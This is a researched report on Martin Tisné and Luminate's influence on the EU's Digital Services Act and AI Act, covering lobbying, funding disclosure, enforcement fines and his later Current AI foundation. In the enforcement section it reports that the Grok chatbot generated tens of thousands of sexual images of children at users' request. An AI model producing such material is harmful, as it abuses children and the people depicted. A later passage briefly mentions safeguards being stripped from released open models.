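| Independent audits of algorithms | Yearly independent audits of the largest platforms, at their own expense |
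| Data for outside researchers | Access for approved researchers who study risks to society |
| Personal accountability for managers | Fines on companies only |

The risk assessments are the part of the act closest to Tisné's argument about collective harm. A platform has to consider its effects on elections, public health or children as a group, and nobody has to prove that it misused their own data.

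In People vs Big Tech's *DSA Reactive* of April 2022, most members celebrated the final deal. Panoptykon's co-founder Katarzyna Szymielewicz said more cautiously that the law might fall short of the overhaul her group had wanted but still contained protections worth having. Her verdict seems the fairest, since the campaign lost on the business model but made substantial gains on transparency.

### A billionaire's money

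Glenn Greenwald, a journalist who had co-founded The Intercept with Omidyar's money, attacked the Haugen campaign within days of Politico's first report. In *Pierre Omidyar's Financing of the Facebook "Whistleblower" Campaign Reveals a Great Deal*, he described it as an attempt by the rich to end free debate on the internet. A milder concern is that nobody in Europe elected Omidyar, yet his money helped one witness reach ministers in several countries.

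Tisné's defenders can point out that Facebook declared €5.7 million of lobbying in 2020, while AWO, a Brussels firm whose main client was Reset, declared at most €199,000. Facebook's vice president Nick Clegg invited Alexandra Geese, one of Parliament's negotiators, to dinner, and a Google vice president approached her at her office. Haugen was already famous when she reached Brussels, and members would surely have heard her without Luminate's help.

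These comparisons show that Omidyar's side didn't drown out the industry, but they are less useful for judging disclosure. Someone who has dinner with Meta's lobbyist knows who is paying, whereas Haugen appeared as an individual with a story to tell. RealClearPolicy's *The Tech Billionaire Aiding the Facebook Whistleblower* (2021), which reprints the start of Politico's article, describes the financial support as previously unreported. Members of the European Parliament could have known about it by her hearing, but only because journalists had found out. Luminate's October statement promised direct support for public debate about Haugen's disclosures but didn't mention that it was already helping with her press and political meetings, though it would have lost little by saying so.

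### Too hard on platforms, or too soft?

Advertisers argued that the GDPR already governed the use of personal data, and that if the DSA restricted it too, two sets of regulators could reach different conclusions about the same advert. After the deal, the advertising trade association IAB Europe (2022) was relieved that the final text mostly avoided this overlap. The worry was reasonable, but a second regulator is useful if the first is slow, and data protection authorities had struggled to enforce the GDPR against the largest companies.

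The political scientist Gerda Falkner makes the opposite complaint. Falkner (2026), in *Favouring Platforms over Citizens?*, collected 280 articles from two specialist news services in Brussels and found 664 demands about the DSA, on 29 topics. For the four most disputed topics, she ranked the options from least to most regulation and checked which one the EU had chosen. The EU chose the weakest option on liability, illegal content and harmful content, and the second weakest on tracking and profiling. She quotes a press report in which sources in Parliament said lobbyists pressed hardest on advertising.

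Her findings on advertising match what the campaigners said, although her table of results lists only the ban for children and omits the one on sensitive data. Her scale is more doubtful on the other topics. For illegal content, the "maximal" option for protecting citizens is general monitoring, under which platforms check everything users post. Many digital rights groups see that as a threat to citizens, so rejecting it did not benefit only the platforms. She also covers only the most disputed topics, where companies had the most reason to fight. This leaves out audits and data access, which campaigners count among their successes.

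### The charge of censorship

American Republicans say the DSA goes much too far. *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a report by House Judiciary Committee staff, describes the law as the culmination of a ten-year campaign by the European Commission to suppress political speech. The staff obtained thousands of documents from technology companies by subpoena. Many concern voluntary codes and pandemic-era requests from before the DSA became law, so they are better evidence about the Commission's habits than about the statute.

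The strongest evidence concerns TikTok, which revised its worldwide content rules in 2024, mainly to comply with the DSA, according to an internal summary. The new rules restricted, among other things, "coded statements" that "normalize inequitable treatment". The staff also cite a letter warning of action under the DSA, which Breton sent to Elon Musk in August 2024, before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X. The Commission said Breton had acted without approval.

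The DSA doesn't order platforms to remove lawful posts, which is why Falkner scores it as weak on harmful content. But it does require the largest platforms to reduce risks to public debate and public health, and a cautious company may decide that deleting lawful posts is the safest way to comply. TikTok's documents suggest that this has happened and affected users outside Europe. They don't show that the Commission dictated the wording.

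In its 2021 statement, Luminate asked for rules on product design and rejected regulating particular kinds of speech, so this criticism mostly doesn't apply to that statement. It applies more to the later goals of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, because if platforms must stop promoting "harmful" content that is legal, somebody has to decide what counts as harmful.

### What enforcement has produced

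The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA on 5 December 2025, against X, for €120 million. It gave three grounds, none of which concerned what users posted: anyone could buy a blue checkmark, which could mislead users about who was genuine; X's public archive of adverts was poor; and researchers faced obstacles in getting public data. The last two grounds concern the transparency that campaigners had demanded.

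The Commission accepted changes that X offered in July 2026, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026), but X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X in court. The Jerusalem Post's *US clashes with EU over $136 million fine* quotes a department official who accused the Commission of trying to regulate American companies outside its jurisdiction. The Commission replied that Europe has a sovereign right to make laws that protect its citizens.

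The larger fines have gone to Chinese shopping sites. Temu was fined €200 million because its risk assessment relied on general information about online shopping without properly examining its own service, including whether its recommendations promoted illegal products. In October 2026, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to fix this (Euronews, *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan*, 2026). AliExpress was fined €550 million in July for failing to stop sales of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods, the largest DSA fine at the time (Stan, *AliExpress fine*, 2026). These fines give platforms some reason to take risk assessments seriously, but they have little to do with the social media business model that Luminate was attacking.

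The cases closest to Luminate's complaint are unfinished. In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an overview for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) describes preliminary findings against TikTok, Facebook and Instagram over infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. A preliminary finding gives the company a chance to reply and carries no fine. If the Commission confirms the findings, it will be regulating what platforms build to hold people's attention, as Luminate asked in 2021.

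On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made binding Meta's promises to simplify how users report illegal content and challenge its moderation decisions, and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Three days later the Commission issued a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect users from scam adverts. Its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* reports millions of such adverts, seen billions of times in the EU.

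The Commission is also investigating Grok, the AI chatbot on X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users asked it to undress people in photographs, including children, and it produced at least 23,000 sexual images of children, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle argues that the DSA's risk duties should have helped prevent this, and doubts that the Commission can deal with more disputed harms if it can't enforce the law here.

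## How did he and Luminate approach the AI Act, and what did he carry into his later work on AI?

Luminate's part in the AI Act was mostly financial. It helped set up a fund that paid campaign groups to learn about AI and lobby on it, and the fund announced its main grants the same month the Commission proposed the law. Searches found no public comment by Tisné on the Act while the EU was negotiating it, although the final text contains weaker versions of much of what he had asked for in 2020. Since leaving Luminate, he has talked less about restraining technology companies and more about building alternatives to them.

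### The European AI Fund

Seven foundations, including Luminate, Mozilla and Open Society Foundations, launched the European AI Fund in September 2020. Mozilla's *Launching the European AI Fund* traces the idea to a meeting of donors at its Berlin office a year earlier. The fund is now called the European AI & Society Fund.

In a pooled fund, donors combine their money and decide together who gets it. A campaign group can then make one application instead of applying to each donor separately, and a foundation that knows little about AI can rely on the other donors' staff. Pooling also makes it nearly impossible to tell which donor funded which grant.

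The first call offered €1 million. According to the European AI Fund's *Annual Report August 2020*, 220 organisations from 28 countries applied. A committee of donors invited 32 of them to submit full proposals, took comments from five outside experts, and chose 16. The donors raised the budget to €1.55 million because they thought the work was urgent. Each group received between €50,000 and €150,000 for 12 to 18 months, enough for roughly one extra member of staff.

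Besides contributing money, Luminate had a say in the fund's decisions through Swee Leng Harris, a Luminate principal who was one of the two elected co-chairs of its steering committee. What Tisné himself did for the fund isn't public.

Several of the 16 groups planned to work on the AI Act or on the problems it covers:

- Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted to stop live facial recognition and software that claims to detect emotions or gender.
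- EDRi wanted the law to ban uses that violate fundamental rights, and planned to bring social justice groups into the debate.
- AlgorithmWatch in Germany and the ePaństwo Foundation in Poland both worked on impact assessments for automated decisions.
- ANEC, which represents consumers when industry writes technical standards, wanted standards that would make AI products safe and accessible.

The campaigners got part of what they wanted. The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but allows it at borders and in policing. It also bans live facial recognition by police in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The Commission's first draft already contained that ban with similar exceptions, so it can't be credited to the grantees. Parliament added the ban on emotion recognition later,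 after many groups with different donors had asked for it. No evidence links that ban to Luminate's contribution to the pooled fund.

Luminate later gave the European AI & Society Fund another $1 million. The fund's *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work* is undated, but it mentions the start of a new EU political cycle, which suggests it was written in 2024, after Tisné had left his staff job. By then the fund was running a €4 million programme to help campaigners test the new laws, seek redress and find gaps.

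### The dispute over foundation models

Tisné's essay on collective data rights appeared five weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, but the lawsuits and source code access he recommended in it relied on other laws.

The hardest argument came late in the negotiations, over models like the one behind ChatGPT. The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its intended use, and such models have no single use. Parliament therefore added rules for "foundation models" in June 2023, as the law firm CMS's *General purpose AI models* (2024) explains. France and Germany wanted much lighter rules than Parliament and the Commission did, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

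Those governments feared that compliance costs would hold back European companies. Shrishak (2023), a researcher at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, replied in Euronews that leaving the models unregulated would help American companies dominate. The council was one of the fund's 16 grantees, but its grant was for a separate project that used data protection rights to uncover automated decisions.

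Tisné started at AI Collaborative that same month. The Paris Peace Forum said in 2023 that the organisation was created to "help regulate" AI on democratic principles and to give the public a voice in that regulation. His move there would have been a natural time to comment on the French position. If he disagreed with it, he doesn't seem to have said so publicly, and by early 2025 he was the French government's envoy.

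In the end the negotiators kept binding rules. Companies that make general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of their training data, and the makers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce risks to society as a whole. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*

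### His 2020 demands and the final Act

The Public Interest Data Bill, Tisné's one-page outline of a law, is useful for comparison because he published it nine months before the Commission's proposal.

Impact assessments are where the Act came closest to what Tisné wanted. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess which people and groups a high-risk system could harm. They must do this before first using the system, and update the assessment when circumstances change. But the duty covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer can use software that targets job adverts without making an assessment, even though the Act classes that software as high-risk. Tisné had used the choice of which advert to show as an example of a small decision that adds up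 across a group. He also wanted organisations to publish the results, but they report them to a national regulator instead, and the public sees at most a summary, generally from public bodies.

The Act goes further than the GDPR on transparency. It applies even when a system uses no personal data, and people can ask for an explanation of a significant decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human made the final choice. Tisné had asked for both. He had also wanted firms to open up the source code of high-risk algorithms, but under the Act regulators can demand the code only in some cases, and the public can't.

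Public participation, which Tisné wanted to be compulsory, fared worst. Parliament's draft would have required organisations to involve representatives of the affected groups in the assessment. The final Act mentions this only in its non-binding preamble, which says organisations "could" involve them. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before introducing high-risk AI, but they don't have to ask for workers' views.

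The Act's sanctions are strong on paper, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for banned uses and up to 3% for most other breaches. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can demand the documentation that companies must keep, much as Tisné proposed. The Act also obliges member states to give regulators enough money and technical staff, but the GDPR contains a similar obligation, and Tisné had still complained about how few technical experts the data protection authorities had.

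### What happened to "groups of persons"

Tisné mainly complained that the law protected individuals and ignored groups. Parliament tried to change this in June 2023 with amendments that would have recognised a group as an "affected person" and counted a threat to a particular group as a "significant risk".

In *Groups of Persons in the Proposed AI Act Amendments*, Nikiforov welcomed the change because AI can harm people whose data it never used, as Tisné had argued in 2020. But Nikiforov found serious gaps. Parliament hadn't defined a group, and it was unclear how a company would explain a system's logic to a group or how the group would get redress.

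The negotiators dropped both definitions. The Act still mentions groups in its provisions on impact assessments and in several of its bans, including the ban on social scoring, where the Commission's first draft had already mentioned them.

Parliament wanted the AI Act to ban police software that profiles individuals or groups to predict offences. The final ban covers only predictions about an individual, and only if they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. Like the GDPR, it therefore does not protect the residents of a district that police patrol more heavily because of anonymised statistics.

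The AI Act did address Tisné's best-known example of inferred harm. It bans software that uses a person's face or other biometric data to deduce their sexual orientation, and the ban has applied since February 2025. Because the ban concerns the classification of individuals, lawmakers didn't have to define a group. This gives some support to his 2018 argument that the law should control what organisations do with data, and it suggests that banning a harmful use can work better than giving rights to a group nobody can define.

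His third category, optimised harm, falls mostly under the DSA. Parliament had wanted to treat the recommendation systems of the largest social media platforms as high-risk AI, but the negotiators removed this provision.

These similarities are poor evidence that lawmakers had read Tisné. AI Now, a New York research institute he helped set up, published a framework for algorithmic impact assessments in 2018. Nikiforov draws on the same scholarship about group privacy that Tisné credited.

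Some of the provisions closest to his demands don't apply yet. Organisations were due to start making impact assessments in August 2026, but the amendment of July 2026 postponed this until December 2027. The amendment's later date, August 2028, applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't change the bans or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

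### The Paris summit and Current AI

Britain held the first international AI summit, which focused mainly on safety, at Bletchley Park in 2023. France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and Tisné was its envoy for public interest AI. Computer Weekly calls him a key organiser.

On the second day he launched Current AI, a foundation he founded and whose board he chairs, according to Groupe d'études géopolitiques. It makes grants for data, open-source tools and AI accountability. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) puts the initial investment at $400 million. The core partners were the French government, AI Collaborative, three American foundations, Google and Salesforce. The announcement also lists nine countries as partners, including Germany, Kenya and Chile, but doesn't give the amount promised by any of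 them or by any other donor.

The list of supporters was surprising given Tisné's earlier essays, which used Google as a main example of what was wrong with the data economy. The heads of Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a French and a German AI company that had opposed strict rules on foundation models in 2023, also endorsed the foundation. Tisné had decided that he needed such companies, and told NDTV before the summit that bending AI towards the public interest required "both the public sector and the private sector". He also sits on the board of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose other directors include people from Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

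Current AI started slowly. According to Tisné's Bluesky account, it appointed an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive in July. Ayah Bdeir, who had led Mozilla's AI strategy, now has the job. The foundation hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years, but in mid-2026 Bdeir's *Biography* still described it as a "$400M+" partnership, so it probably still has to raise most of the money.

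### What he means by public interest AI

Tisné uses the phrase for AI that fits a country's history, culture and public needs, such as better healthcare, and that the country doesn't have to rent on a foreign company's terms. He doesn't define it strictly. InternetLab's question about what "public interest" meant in his 2020 bill applies here too.

In an interview for *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (Kahn, 2025), Tisné said that the main shortage was data, while most governments were worrying about computing power. Much of the data that might help to cure cancer isn't on the internet, and governments often hold it or could create it. He also favoured small models built for one purpose, because they are easier to check for bias and use less energy.

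He set out the political side of this in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), an essay published by Groupe d'études géopolitiques. He argues that only the United States and China can hope to control everything AI depends on, from chips to finished applications. He says other countries should stop trying to do so alone and should instead share open models, which anyone can use, study, modify and pass on. He compares this with the Cold War's Non-Aligned Movement. In his view, a country is sovereign if it can cope when a supplier changes its terms, even if it doesn't own the technology.

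He argues that models of similar ability are becoming interchangeable, so for most public purposes the data and the final product matter more than who made the underlying model. An open model protects a country from losing what it already has, but it doesn't guarantee a better one next year, because somebody still has to pay to train it and few outside the largest companies can.

Much of his older thinking survives in his example of breast cancer research. Researchers need patients' treatment records and probably their genetic data, and he writes that patients will share these only if they trust that nobody will use them against them, for instance in setting insurance rates. He had also used the example of an insurer who sorts people into categories in 2018. But his 2020 argument reveals a weakness in the new plan. Even if patients share their records on the promise that no insurer will ever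 see them, a model trained on those records could still help an insurer judge people who shared nothing. The promise doesn't cover those people, who need a law that the essay doesn't propose.

### Catastrophic risk

In his 2026 essay, Tisné says almost nothing about the danger that AI could cause a catastrophe, for example by escaping human control or helping someone build a biological weapon. He calls the present an "existential moment", but he means it politically. He mentions once that the world may need to "rein in" AI development, without saying when. He mentions alignment, in the sense of getting AI to do what its designers intend, only to distinguish it from his geopolitical use of the word.

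The omission matters because he recommends openness so strongly. Once a company releases a model for download, it can't recall the model or stop people from removing its safeguards. The small, specialised models he prefers are probably not dangerous in this way, but his case for openness isn't limited to them.

The French government had reasons to play down existential risks. Months before the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that France's AI commission had called them hypothetical. Carnegie thought France needed to do more than reject other countries' framing of the issue. Tisné's silence may partly reflect whom he was working for in 2025, though that doesn't explain an essay he published a year later.

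### Can building alternatives weaken regulation?

DGA Group's *Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025) says the summit moved safety to side events and promoted public interest AI as a "partial substitute". This points to a problem with Tisné's new approach. Ministers who announce a new foundation get credit for acting on AI without upsetting any company. A government that wants its own AI industry to succeed also has a reason to go easy on it, as France did in 2023. A foundation that takes money from Google may hesitate to fund work against it.

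Searches found no direct reply from Tisné. His defenders could point out that Current AI set out to fund auditing and transparency, among other things, and that AI Collaborative now supports the European AI & Society Fund, according to the fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Since 2020, the fund has given €13.6 million to groups in 27 countries, many of which campaign for stricter rules. Tisné's organisation therefore still funds pressure on companies and governments, much as Luminate did, though he now says little about it himself.

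His concern with collective decisions hasn't changed either. As the summit's envoy he wrote that the choices AI influences, such as who finds work, "are collective choices" and that society must remain in control of them. But he now hopes to achieve this differently. In 2020 he wanted regulators to force companies to open up their algorithms and listen to the public. In 2026 he wants governments to pay for open tools and shape the market, and he cites British open banking as a model. Open banking is an example of regulation, though, because Britain's competition authority had to order the nine largest banks to let customers share their account data with rivals.
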